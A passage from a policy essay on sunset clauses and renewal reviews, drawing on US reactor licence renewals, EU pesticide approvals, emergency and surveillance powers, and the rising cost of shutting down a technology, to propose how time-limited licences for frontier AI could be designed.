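Other changes remove a layer of checking. Under a rule published in November 2026, the Advisory Committee would no longer have to examine every renewal and would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections force the agency to withdraw it. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, welcomes it on behalf of investors and puts the saving at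 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 of travel per renewal. This saving is very small compared with the loss of a guaranteed second opinion on 20 more years of operation.

The NRC has also proposed renewing licences for 40 years instead of 20. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the agency expected to issue the final rule in December. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would open a path to 100 years of operation, according to American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. A reactor now licensed for 60 years would need one more review to reach 100, instead of two. The NRC's stated reason is that most American reactors are already running past 40 years and following their approved ageing programmes. This is decent evidence about a reactor's sixth decade, but no American power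 reactor has yet reached its seventh decade of operation.

### The 2007 audit

In 2007 the NRC's internal watchdog examined how well staff documented their reviews. For NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s License Renewal Program* (2007), auditors picked 13 applications from 2000 to 2006, chosen to cover a range of plants and not at random. They looked at what the NRC's reports said about operating experience, the record of a plant's past faults and repairs, for 11 kinds of ageing programme. This gave them 458 passages, which they graded by colour:

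| Grade | What the NRC's passage contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A description of the method and independent support for the conclusion | 11 | 2.4% |
| Yellow | Mostly the owner's account, restated or discussed with the owner's staff | 288 | 62.9% |
| Red | No mention of a method, or no specific support for the conclusion | 159 | 34.7% |

The staff had written nothing substantive of their own in 350 passages, or 76%. These were the 159 red passages and 191 yellow ones that were identical or nearly identical to the owner's application.

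Participants in the dispute over Indian Point soon cited these figures, not always accurately. The Town of Cortlandt, which said it did not necessarily oppose renewal, wrote that more than 97% of 458 "representative" safety reports failed to show an independent review. That percentage is correct for everything graded below green, but the auditors had graded passages rather than whole reports, and they warned against generalizing from their sample. The town also wrote that over a third of the reports copied the owner's statements. That appears to be the share graded red, whereas the audit's figure for copying is 42%.

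The audit's table suggests that the reports improved. In the five applications from 2000 to 2003, 56% of passages were red, compared with 22% in the eight later ones. But the green share, which matters most, rose only from 0.6% to 3.5%. Staff had mostly gone from giving no explanation to giving the owner's.

Some copying had an innocent explanation. Staff told the auditors that an owner could copy text from the NRC's own guidance into an application, and the NRC could then copy it into the evaluation. The auditors also accepted that staff might have done independent work without documenting it.

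The Oconee plant in South Carolina provides stronger evidence that the reviews themselves were weak. Its owner wrote in 1998 that it had found and repaired minor failures in the protective coatings inside the containment building. The plant's fault database held six entries on degraded coatings from before the application, two more from before the NRC granted the renewal in 2000, and another twelve from after the renewal through 2003. The NRC's reports showed no sign that anyone had searched the database, and in 2004 an inspector photographed coatings that were still deteriorating.

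Reviewers said they generally did not search the plants' records, and one thought it was the owner's job to report anything unusual. Searching would not have been difficult. The auditors tried it at two sites with software they had never used, and needed about five hours at each to learn the system and search the records of three plants. They found matters worth following up at every plant. The reviewers' managers also forbade them to take the owner's documents away, because the agency might then have to make the documents public, so the reviewers wrote their reports from notes and memory.

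This weakness also affected the next stage of the review. Members of the Advisory Committee told the auditors they relied on the staff's reports. When those reports repeat the application, the committee bases its opinion on the same evidence as the staff.

#### What the NRC changed

The inspector general made eight recommendations, including standards for writing reports and rules for checking operating experience. NRC managers formally disputed only the finding on "backfitting", the agency's term for imposing new requirements on a plant that already has a licence. Staff must justify such requirements in writing. In November 2006, staff began asking applicants with a certain type of steel containment to monitor areas that are hard to inspect, without assessing whether plants with renewed licences should do the same. The auditors thought the backfitting rule applied here, but the managers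 disagreed. Either way, an owner who had applied early could avoid a standard that later applicants had to meet.

Environmental groups petitioned the NRC to suspend its pending reviews, including Indian Point's, until it had corrected the problems. The commissioners refused in October 2008, but practice did change, and later safety evaluations commonly record that staff searched the plant's operating records themselves. AI could make that search much quicker, which would correct the fault that the auditors found. But if it were used instead to produce fluent summaries of the owner's application, the fault would be harder to spot.

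### Does universal approval mean a weak review?

Critics see a regulator that has never refused a renewal as captured by the industry it oversees. Defenders reply that owners of weak plants never apply, and that daily inspection, not renewal, keeps reactors safe. If one in 20 plants that applied were unfit, and the NRC always noticed and refused them, the chance of no refusals across roughly 75 decisions would be 0.95⁷⁵, or about 2%. So either unfit plants rarely apply, or reviewers miss them, or the procedure lets them improve their applications until they pass, and the approvals alone are not enough to tell which.

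There is good evidence that the worst plants drop out. The owner of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts had planned to make it one of the first plants to seek renewal, but closed it for good in 1992 after NRC staff questioned whether radiation had made the reactor vessel brittle. Crystal River in Florida, whose concrete containment had cracked during a repair, closed in February 2013, the same month its owner withdrew the renewal application. San Onofre in California closed that year because its new steam generators had failed, and its owner had never applied for renewal. A company that has to spend $20 million on an application has a strong reason to examine its plant before applying.

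Inspection is a less reliable safeguard than defenders suggest. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant, and a few months earlier it had let the owner postpone the shutdown in which workers found the hole. The reactor then stayed shut for two years, which suggests the agency could be strict once it knew about the damage. It renewed the plant's licence in 2015.

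The procedure also makes refusal unlikely even when the reviewers are honest and competent. They judge a plan for managing ageing, and an owner can fix almost any fault in the plan by promising another test or inspection. As in the Byron case, a weakness usually leads to a new condition. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of the review's effect. A better measure would be how much extra repair and monitoring the review led owners to do, but nobody seems to have measured this.

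Selection probably explains why no grossly unfit plants appear among the approvals. It does not show that the reviews caught subtler problems, and Oconee suggests that some early reviews missed them. The defenders' argument also depends on the NRC keeping up its inspections. In March 2026 the agency approved what Nuclear News called a leaner inspection programme. If a light renewal review is acceptable only because of inspections, the NRC should not be cutting back both at once.

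### Ten-yearly reviews in Europe

European Union law requires a full safety reassessment of every nuclear plant at least every ten years. In France, operating permission has no end date, so the reassessment is the main occasion for revisiting earlier safety questions. The operator has to check that the plant still meets its existing rules and compare it with current standards, including those for the newest reactors. The review covers active equipment, floods, earthquakes and severe accidents.

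The broader scope allows the review to require improvements to a plant's original design. In 2021, as the 32 oldest French reactors in service approached 40 years, the regulator decided that they could continue only with major improvements. EDF, the operator, had to add equipment to contain and cool a melted core, which the original 1970s designs did not provide for. American regulators would not normally consider this in a renewal review, because they accept the existing design.

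The weakness of the French system is that a reactor keeps running unless the regulator or the government acts to stop it. Fessenheim, the only plant of that generation to have closed, shut in 2020 because of a political decision, not a failed review. The French review is more demanding, but the American licence has a stricter end date, at least until the owner files for renewal.

### Pesticide renewals

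European pesticide law combines a broad review with an end date. The EU usually approves an active ingredient for up to 10 years at first and up to 15 on renewal. At each renewal the manufacturer must submit new evidence, and reviewers ask again whether the substance is safe enough to sell.

Unlike the NRC, the EU sometimes refuses to renew an approval. Its approval of the insecticide chlorpyrifos ended in January 2020 because of evidence that the chemical could harm children's brains. Some of that evidence had been available for years. The chemist Axel Mie and two colleagues obtained the data from a manufacturer's old rat study and in 2018 reported effects on brain development that the study's own conclusions had left out. The economic cost of refusal was also manageable, since most farmers could switch to other products.

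Switching is harder with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the EU's food safety agency disagreed. Member states could not agree on a long renewal, so the European Commission extended the old approval while they argued. In 2017 they settled on five years, a third of the maximum. The next review also overran, and the approval was extended again, by one year. In 2023 member states again failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the Commission renewed the approval itself, until December 2033.

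The glyphosate review had the same copying problem as the NRC. A study commissioned by members of the European Parliament in 2019 examined the chapters in which German officials assessed published research on health risks, and classed about half of the text as plagiarized from the manufacturers' application. The German agency replied that reviewers normally adopt an applicant's wording after checking that they agree with it. That may be true, but a reader cannot tell which of the copied passages officials checked.

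The EU also has a version of timely renewal. The Commission can extend an approval when a review runs late through no fault of the manufacturer, a condition that US rules don't impose on reactor owners who file on time. These extensions became routine, but in February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant them automatically and must examine whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay.

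In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the end date for most pesticide ingredients. The more hazardous ones would keep theirs, and officials could reassess any other when new evidence appeared. The Commission argues that routine renewals take up the time of experts who could be assessing safer alternatives. The backlog is real, but the proposal would leave officials to decide which substances to reassess. Under such a system, the rat study on chlorpyrifos would have been re-examined only if someone had already suspected the chemical.

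### The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

Texas, like Colorado, sets end dates for its state agencies, but in Texas a permanent body reviews them. The Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, has ten legislators, two members of the public and its own professional staff. It reviews about 130 agencies, each usually once every 12 years.

In Texas, an agency under review first submits a self-evaluation to the Sunset Advisory Commission. The commission's staff then spend months examining the agency's records and interviewing its employees, critics and customers. They first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. The staff publish their own report before a public hearing. The commission then sends its recommendations to the legislature, and the agency closes unless legislators pass a bill to continue it.

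Since 1977 Texas has abolished a little over 40 agencies outright and about 50 more by moving their work elsewhere. With 130 agencies on a 12-year cycle, perhaps one review in twelve has led to outright abolition. Many of the abolished agencies were small, and closing them had little effect on the public. Still, the possibility of abolition is real enough to give the other recommendations weight, and legislators adopt most of them.

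Texas can do this partly because the reviewers do not depend on the agency for information and would not be admitting a mistake by recommending that it close. By contrast, an NRC official who refuses a renewal has to conclude that a plant the NRC has overseen for decades is no longer good enough.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that the applicant did not select. Suppose one applicant in ten is hiding a serious problem. If reviewers find 20% of such problems by reading the application, a clean result lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8%. If they find 70% by searching the applicant's records, a clean result lowers it to about 3%. For a frontier AI licence, the equivalent of the fault database would be the developer's logs of incidents, monitoring alerts and failed tests. The licence should give reviewers the right to search those logs themselves and keep copies throughout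 the term, not only at renewal. Otherwise the developer could withhold the most informative material, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's published report.

The review should include reassessing whether the benefits justify the risks, as overseers did when they first gave permission. The answer can change even if the product has not. A safeguard that was the best available three years ago may now be far behind those of competitors, and a use that seemed harmless with a thousand customers may no longer seem so with a hundred million. Reopening everything at each renewal would be slow and make investors nervous. The French method is a reasonable compromise, in which regulators compare an old plant with the newest standard and ask the operator to close the gap or explain why it cannot.

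Reviewers also need options between full renewal and immediate shutdown, because if those are the only choices, they will nearly always renew a technology that people depend on. The EU was able to renew glyphosate for five years instead of 15, and the NRC was able to take back a 20-year extension that had not yet begun. An AI regulator could shorten the term, bar new customers or exclude the riskiest uses. It should also decide well before the licence ends, so that customers have time to find a replacement.

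## Holding the reauthorization vote

A regulator can renew a reactor licence or a pesticide approval after reviewing a file. Legislators usually keep the decision for themselves when the permission is a broad power, such as holding suspects without charge or reading foreigners' email. They can consider questions that no reviewer has the authority to decide, including whether the public still wants the power. But they seldom refuse to renew it. The political scientist John Finn compared anti-terrorism laws in several countries and concluded that they hardly ever expire, as Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) report in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*.

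The drafter has to decide who votes, how large a majority they need, whether they can amend the text, what report they must receive first, and whether the power ends or continues if no vote is held. These choices interact. For example, a two-thirds requirement protects the public if it applies to renewing the power, but does the opposite if it applies to ending it. American emergency law unintentionally ended up with the second arrangement.

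### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 Senate investigators found that four declared emergencies were still in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. They also found 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president can still declare an emergency alone, but must specify which powers the declaration activates. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every six months, each house of Congress must "meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

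The original act let any member of Congress bring a concurrent resolution to the floor under fast-track rules, as the Niskanen Center's *There’s Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* explains. A concurrent resolution takes effect once both houses pass it, without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed that power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country, but the House of Representatives reversed their decision by a resolution of its own, as the law then allowed. The Court held 7 to 2 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had granted broad powers on the understanding that it could take them back. Without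 the veto, he argued, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or give up control.

In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies act to comply with the ruling. Ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, overriding that veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, whereas 218 and 51 could end an emergency against the president's wishes before the ruling. As a result, 34 senators are now enough to keep an emergency going.

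In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency at the border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him, with 248 of the 286 votes it needed. A second attempt that autumn also failed. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog, counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended, the one for Covid-19. President Biden already planned to end that emergency in May 2023, and he signed Congress's resolution ending it a month early.

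The six-monthly review has achieved even less, because for four decades Congress did not hold it. In a 1987 case about the trade embargo on Nicaragua, a federal appeals court ruled that skipping the review did not end the emergency. The judges read the clause as giving opponents a chance to force a vote.

In 2025 the House closed off that opportunity too. Once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, the committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the House must vote within three more. To avoid votes on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs, the House adopted rules under which each day in a given period "shall not constitute a calendar day". The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* lists three such measures, which the House had included in the rules for other, must-pass bills. One stopped the count of days from 9 April to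 30 September 2025. Another suspended the review outright, eventually until 31 January 2026.

The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that February because the law the president relied on did not authorize them. But courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency is genuine, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). A declaration alone also activates nearly 100 provisions that have no meaningful limits on their use, so judges have few limits to enforce.

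About 50 national emergencies are now in force. A July 2025 count found 51, and Trump has declared more since, including one on 26 August 2026 that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as protecting the bulk-power system. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. In September, Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

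The yearly lapse is a real sunset clause, but the president who holds the emergency powers also decides whether to renew them. Diamond notes that in January 2026 Trump extended a "National Energy Emergency" for another year without further explanation, although his administration was blocking wind projects that would have supplied energy. Presidents of both parties have renewed their predecessors' emergencies, and the Cato Institute observes that each party loses interest in limits when its own president is in office. Somin (2026) complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often tried to turn these powers into blank checks.

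#### Reversing the default

Several bills would end national emergencies automatically unless Congress approved them. The 2019 version of the ARTICLE ONE Act would have set the limit at 30 days, as Aftergood (2019) explained in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*. In the three-body calculation, this would turn a permanent permission into one that needs renewal. The president can be counted on to approve, so either house could end an emergency by withholding its approval. Today, even a large majority in both houses may not be enough to end one.

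A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would allow 20 "session days" in the Senate and 20 "legislative days" in the House. Counting legislative days is risky because each one lasts until the chamber adjourns, which can be much longer than 24 hours. A House majority that has already stopped the calendar could use long days to prolong an emergency it liked. A date on the ordinary calendar is safer. A newer text from June 2026, also called the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), ends the emergency on the earliest of several possible dates, including any that Congress or the president sets.

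Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that would reduce his powers. Congress could have set the right default much more easily in 1976, when President Ford was willing to sign.

### France and Britain

In both France and Britain, silence ended the emergency powers, and legislators kept renewing them anyway.

On the night of 13 November 2015 terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the French government declared a state of emergency. It let officials order house arrests and searches without a judge's approval. Under a law of 1955, the government can keep a state of emergency going for only 12 days before parliament has to pass a law to extend it. Parliament did so six times. The votes in the National Assembly, which has 577 seats, were as follows:

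| Vote | Length of extension | For and against | Share of those voting for or against | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 3 months | 551–6 | 99% | 95% |
| February 2016 | 3 months | 212–31 | 87% | 37% |
| May 2016 | 2 months | 46–20 | 70% | 8% |
| July 2016 | 6 months | 489–26 | 95% | 85% |
| December 2016 | About 7 months | 288–32 | 90% | 50% |
| July 2017 | 3½ months | 137–13 | 91% | 24% |

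By May 2016 most deputies were not turning up. The Assembly had extended the emergency powers in February, even though the chair of the committee monitoring the emergency had said in January that the police had already dealt with their main targets and that the extra powers were yielding less and less.

On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Hollande reversed the decision. In the December extension, parliament also suspended a second safeguard, the rule in the 1955 law that an extension lapses soon after the government resigns, so that the 2017 elections would not end the emergency.

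The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new security law put milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Those provisions were also set to expire, at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

Britain took longer to make its temporary terrorism powers permanent. In November 1974, a week after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people from mainland Britain. The act would expire after six months unless both houses approved an order to continue it. Parliament had long kept control of the army by an annual vote, and in 1976 it moved the terrorism powers to yearly renewal. Members could approve or reject each order but could not amend it.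 Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the act for the government in 1983, suggested dropping "temporary" from the title. Parliament replaced the act twice more but kept the word. The powers remained temporary until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

Legislators had good reason to fear a lapse. If they let a power expire and an attack followed, voters would blame them, whereas hardly anyone loses a seat for renewing a power that turns out to be unnecessary.

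#### Two powers that lapsed

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 let judges compel people to testify about terrorism before any charge, and let the police arrest people to prevent an attack. Both powers were hardly used, and they would expire in early 2007 unless both houses passed a resolution to extend them. The Conservative minority government elected in 2006 asked for an extension, but the opposition parties, including the Liberals, who had introduced the powers, defeated the motion in the House of Commons by 159 to 124. Parliament brought the powers back in 2013 with another expiry date.

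In January 2011, Britain let the 28-day limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge lapse. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, the limit fell to 14 days unless a minister renewed the longer one each year with Parliament's approval, and a new coalition government chose not to renew it. Nobody had been held for more than 14 days since 2007, and the police kept the 14-day power, so ministers could let the longer limit lapse without appearing to leave the public unprotected.

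### Covid-19 powers

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in about four days in March 2020, and Scotland's parliament passed its own bill in one. Ministers agreed to a two-year limit on most of the British act and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Molloy and colleagues compare such laws with those passed after terrorist attacks. Both kinds restrict basic liberties, give security forces more to do and go through parliament quickly on incomplete information.

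The first six-monthly vote took place on 30 September 2020, after a 90-minute debate. Members could only keep the temporary powers or end them all. Dozens of government backbenchers supported an amendment that would have given Parliament a say before new national restrictions took effect, but the Speaker ruled that the act did not allow amendments. Members voted 330 to 24 to keep the powers. They kept them again in March 2021, by 484 votes to 76, and that October, without a formal vote.

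Even a vote to end the powers would have left the lockdowns in force, because ministers had imposed most of them under a public health act of 1984, which the six-monthly vote did not cover. The vote still gave the rebels some leverage, since ministers promised on the day of the first one to consult Parliament in advance on major national measures where possible.

In *Approach with Caution*, Molloy (2021) argues that sunset clauses without effective review can do harm, because they make it easier to grant emergency powers that then become normal. Molloy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a study of terrorism and Covid-19 laws in several countries. They recommend drafting the clauses clearly and requiring a substantive review, for example by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it votes. In a foreword to the study, Philip Norton, a political scientist and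 member of the House of Lords, adds that renewal debates are often short and poorly attended.

Their examples illustrate the problem well but are not a systematic sample, and the study came out in February 2022, a month before most of what was left of the British act expired on schedule. Ireland's main Covid-19 powers, originally due to end in November 2020, also lapsed that spring after several extensions. Pandemic powers probably ended more readily than terrorism powers because the restrictions affected nearly everyone and people could see the danger receding. Terrorism powers affect only a few people, and no government can announce that terrorism is over.

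A powerful technology could resemble either case. If its harms fell on everyone and were easy to see, legislators would face pressure to reconsider. If the harms fell on a minority while most voters enjoyed the product, the votes would probably be more like Britain's after 1974.

### When Section 702 fell due

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages to Americans. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was contested, partly because members could amend the bill. One amendment would have required officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. It failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. To win over doubters, House leaders cut the extension from five years to two.

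In 2026 Congress postponed the April deadline to 12 June but could not agree on anything further. A procedural vote failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short-term extension as members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 then expired for the first time, as DiMolfetta (2026) had foreseen in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

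The immediate dispute was over who would oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, for the job, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Some members also had long-standing objections to the surveillance itself, but the lapse is poor evidence that Congress had evaluated the programme and judged it inadequate.

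The lapse of Section 702 shows that a government's dependence on a power does not guarantee its renewal. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*. Members of Congress could risk a lapse partly because it would not stop the surveillance at once. A special court approves the programme's procedures for a year at a time, and the 2008 law keeps an existing approval in force until it expires.

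This grace period works much like timely renewal. It softened the deadline and made agreement less urgent, but without it the personnel dispute could have cut off intelligence collection overnight. A drafter should include a short grace period of fixed length. Under Section 702, the length depends on when the court last gave its approval, and can range from a few days to almost a year.

### Programmes that outlive their authorization

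An end date has no effect if the power can continue on some other legal basis. Congress normally funds a federal programme in two steps, first passing a law that authorizes spending for a number of years and then appropriating the money each year. When the authorization runs out, Congress often keeps appropriating money anyway. House rules forbid this, but the House regularly waives them.

The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress, counted 1,264 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2024 began. Congress still appropriated about $516 billion that year for activities under 491 of them. The largest item was veterans' medical care, whose authorization had expired in 1998. Congress did not want to close veterans' hospitals, and the yearly appropriation let it keep them open without debating the programme as a whole.

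An AI system could likewise stay in use after its permission expired if government departments could keep paying for it under existing contracts. To prevent this, the drafter would have to apply the end date to the funding and the contracts as well.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman designed a voting rule to stop emergencies from becoming routine. His 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution* would let the executive act alone only until the legislature can meet, which should take about a week. The state of emergency would then lapse unless a simple majority approved it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require a 60% vote, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

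In the 100-seat chamber below, 90 members support the emergency at first, eight drop away before each later vote, and every extension lasts two months:

| Vote | Votes needed | Members who can block it | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | 51 | 50 | 90 | Extended |
| Two months later | 60 | 41 | 82 | Extended |
| Four months later | 70 | 31 | 74 | Extended |
| Six months later | 80 | 21 | 66 | Ends |

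Under simple majority rule, this emergency would survive with 66 votes and then 58, and end only at the ten-month vote, with 50. Ackerman's rule ends it four months earlier. The rule also gives the government a reason to use its powers moderately from the start, because it will soon need opposition votes.

The obvious objection is that by the fourth vote, 21 members could withhold their support until they got something unrelated, and the fight over Pulte suggests that some would. A defender can answer that a minority that blocked an extension over a side issue would be blamed for the next attack. That risk would be a fairly strong deterrent to a party that hopes to govern, but a weaker one to a small party whose voters oppose the powers anyway.

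The emergency could also end at the wrong moment. If the rule had applied to the French votes, counting only members who voted for or against, the first two extensions would have passed easily. The third would have needed 70% and got 46 of 66 votes, one short. The emergency would have lapsed in late May 2016, seven weeks before the attack in Nice. The comparison is a little unfair, because more deputies would have turned up if the result had been in doubt. The government could also have declared a new emergency after the attack and started again at the first step. There is little sign that keeping the powers made a difference to the attack, since they were in force that day and did not prevent it.

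Governments may also avoid the rule altogether. South Africa's constitution has a shorter version, which requires a simple majority to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60% each time after that. For just over two years during Covid-19, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the special powers a month at a time without a vote in parliament.

Rising majorities suit a power that people should need less over time, but people usually come to need a widely used technology more. In its sixth year, an AI permission might support hospitals and payment systems, and under Ackerman's rule 21 members out of 100 could then threaten to shut them down. The rule makes more sense for expansion. A simple majority could keep existing uses going, while each step to a more capable class of system would need a larger one. A minority could then block the next step without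 taking away what people already relied on.

### Where legislators really reconsidered

There is little research on which features work. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018) used several methods to study how temporary laws work in practice and whether they encourage experiment and better regulation, as their supporters hope. He did so because theory had grown much faster than evidence, and he called the study a first step. Conclusions from a handful of famous cases therefore have to be tentative.

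Expiry by default seems to be necessary. Canada's arrest powers, Britain's 28-day limit and Section 702 all ended under rules that required someone to act to keep them. Under the National Emergencies Act, opponents have to act to end an emergency, and Congress has ended only one in 50 years, with the president's consent. But expiry by default is not enough, since France and Britain repeatedly renewed powers that would otherwise have lapsed.

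The immediate consequences of refusing renewal were also bearable in each of these lapses. The Canadian powers had hardly been used, the British police could still hold suspects for 14 days, and Section 702 had its grace period. In Britain, a different government had also taken office since the power began, so ministers could drop it without admitting a mistake.

These cases support requiring a report less than one might expect. The French Assembly had good information from its own committee and extended the emergency anyway. A report probably helps most when members can amend the text in response, as the House nearly did with the warrant requirement in 2024. If they can only accept or reject the whole power, evidence that one part is useless will seldom change the result. Amendments should be limited to the power itself, or members will use the deadline to bargain over other things.

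These cases suggest that each chamber should hold a separate vote on renewing an AI permission, on a calendar date about six months after a general election. Renewal should need a majority of all members, not only of those present. Only two of the six French extensions would have met that test in the Assembly, and the one in December 2016 would have failed by a single vote. The six-month grace period for existing services that suits late licence reviews would also let legislators reject renewal without causing an immediate crisis.

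## Keeping the ability to shut the technology down

Legislatures have mostly let a legal power lapse only when they could manage without it. A vote against renewal makes a technology unlawful, but someone still has to switch it off, and people who relied on it for electricity or medical scans need another source.

Being able to shut a technology down requires a switch that works. The law must give someone clear authority to use it and settle who bears the losses. For a shutdown to be economically workable, users need a substitute, with enough stock and trained staff to put it into service.

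The economic ability to shut a technology down is the easiest to lose, because maintaining a substitute costs money every year and seems to achieve nothing. In February 2010 the US Coast Guard began switching off Loran-C, a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for navigation before satellites. The government expected to save $190 million over five years. But Loran was the most likely backup for GPS. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS would cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. By then Congress had passed a law calling for a new land-based backup.

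Skills fade as well. In 2025 the Polish doctor Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so AI might not explain the whole drop. But if a hospital's doctors never practise without AI, they could stop being an adequate substitute for it, even if the hospital keeps them all.

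### When stopping becomes too expensive

Suppose stopping a technology would avoid harm worth three times what stopping would cost today, and the cost of stopping grows by 25% a year as people come to rely on the technology. After *t* years, the cost is 1.25ᵗ times today's. The harm avoided by refusing renewal exceeds the cost until 1.25ᵗ reaches 3, at *t* = ln 3 / ln 1.25, or about 4.9 years.

| Year | Cost of stopping | Harm avoided | Net gain from stopping |
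|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 3 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 3 | −0.81 |

With a three-year term, overseers can realistically refuse the first renewal but not the second. With a five-year term, they can't realistically refuse even the first. They would still hold hearings and a vote, but dependence on the technology would have made refusal impractical about a month earlier.

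Substitutes and limits on use both extend the period in which a technology can practically be shut down. A substitute makes stopping easier whenever it happens. A limit on use, such as a rule that AI may read no more than half of a hospital's scans, slows the growth of dependence.

| Measure | Refusal pays until | Real decisions with three-year terms | Real decisions with five-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
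| None | 4.9 years | 1 | 0 |
| Substitute that halves the cost of stopping | 8.0 years | 2 | 1 |
| Limits that slow the growth in cost to 10% a year | 11.5 years | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 18.8 years | 6 | 3 |

Limits on use do more than the substitute in this example, but they also give up some of the technology's benefits from the start.

The same figures suggest how much to spend on a substitute. If overseers discover in year six that the technology is harmful, they will have to put up with it unless they have a substitute, which would let them stop at a cost of about 1.9 and leave a net gain of 1.1. If there is a 20% chance that they will need to stop, the substitute's quasi-option value justifies spending up to 0.22 in total, or nearly 4% of today's stopping cost each year.

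The weakest assumption is that the harm stays the same while the cost of stopping grows. Harm often increases with use too. If harm grew by 10% a year, refusal would be worthwhile for 8.6 years, and if it grew as fast as the cost, refusal would remain worthwhile indefinitely. A company can also shorten this period by making its product hard to leave. If that made the cost grow by 40% a year, refusal would be worthwhile for only 3.3 years.

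### Saving up to close a reactor

Owners of American reactors have to put money aside for dismantling them. The NRC's formula for the minimum starts at $105 million for a large pressurized-water reactor and $135 million for a large boiling-water one, in 1986 prices, and adjusts for the cost of labour, energy and waste disposal. Owners typically pay into a trust fund that they cannot spend on anything else, and report every two years on whether they are saving enough. After closing a plant for good, they have 60 years to finish dismantling it.

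The fund reduces the risk that a company will run out of money and leave taxpayers responsible for a radioactive plant. But it fills slowly, on the assumption that the plant will run for its full term. When Entergy closed Vermont Yankee in December 2014, 17 years before its licence expired, the fund held about $665 million and decommissioning was estimated to cost $1.24 billion. Entergy planned to leave the plant standing for decades while the fund grew. In 2019 it sold the plant to a company that promised to dismantle it much sooner.

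The fund has to be full by the first renewal for overseers to have a real choice. For a three-year licence, that means paying in a third of the money each year.

A nuclear decommissioning fund pays to remove the plant, not to replace its electricity. With AI, switching off the computers costs almost nothing and nearly all the expense falls on the customers, so an equivalent fund would pay hospitals and government departments to go back to older software or to hire and retrain people. A levy on the developer's revenue could finance the fund, which would then grow as more people used the product.

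### Germany's nuclear phase-out

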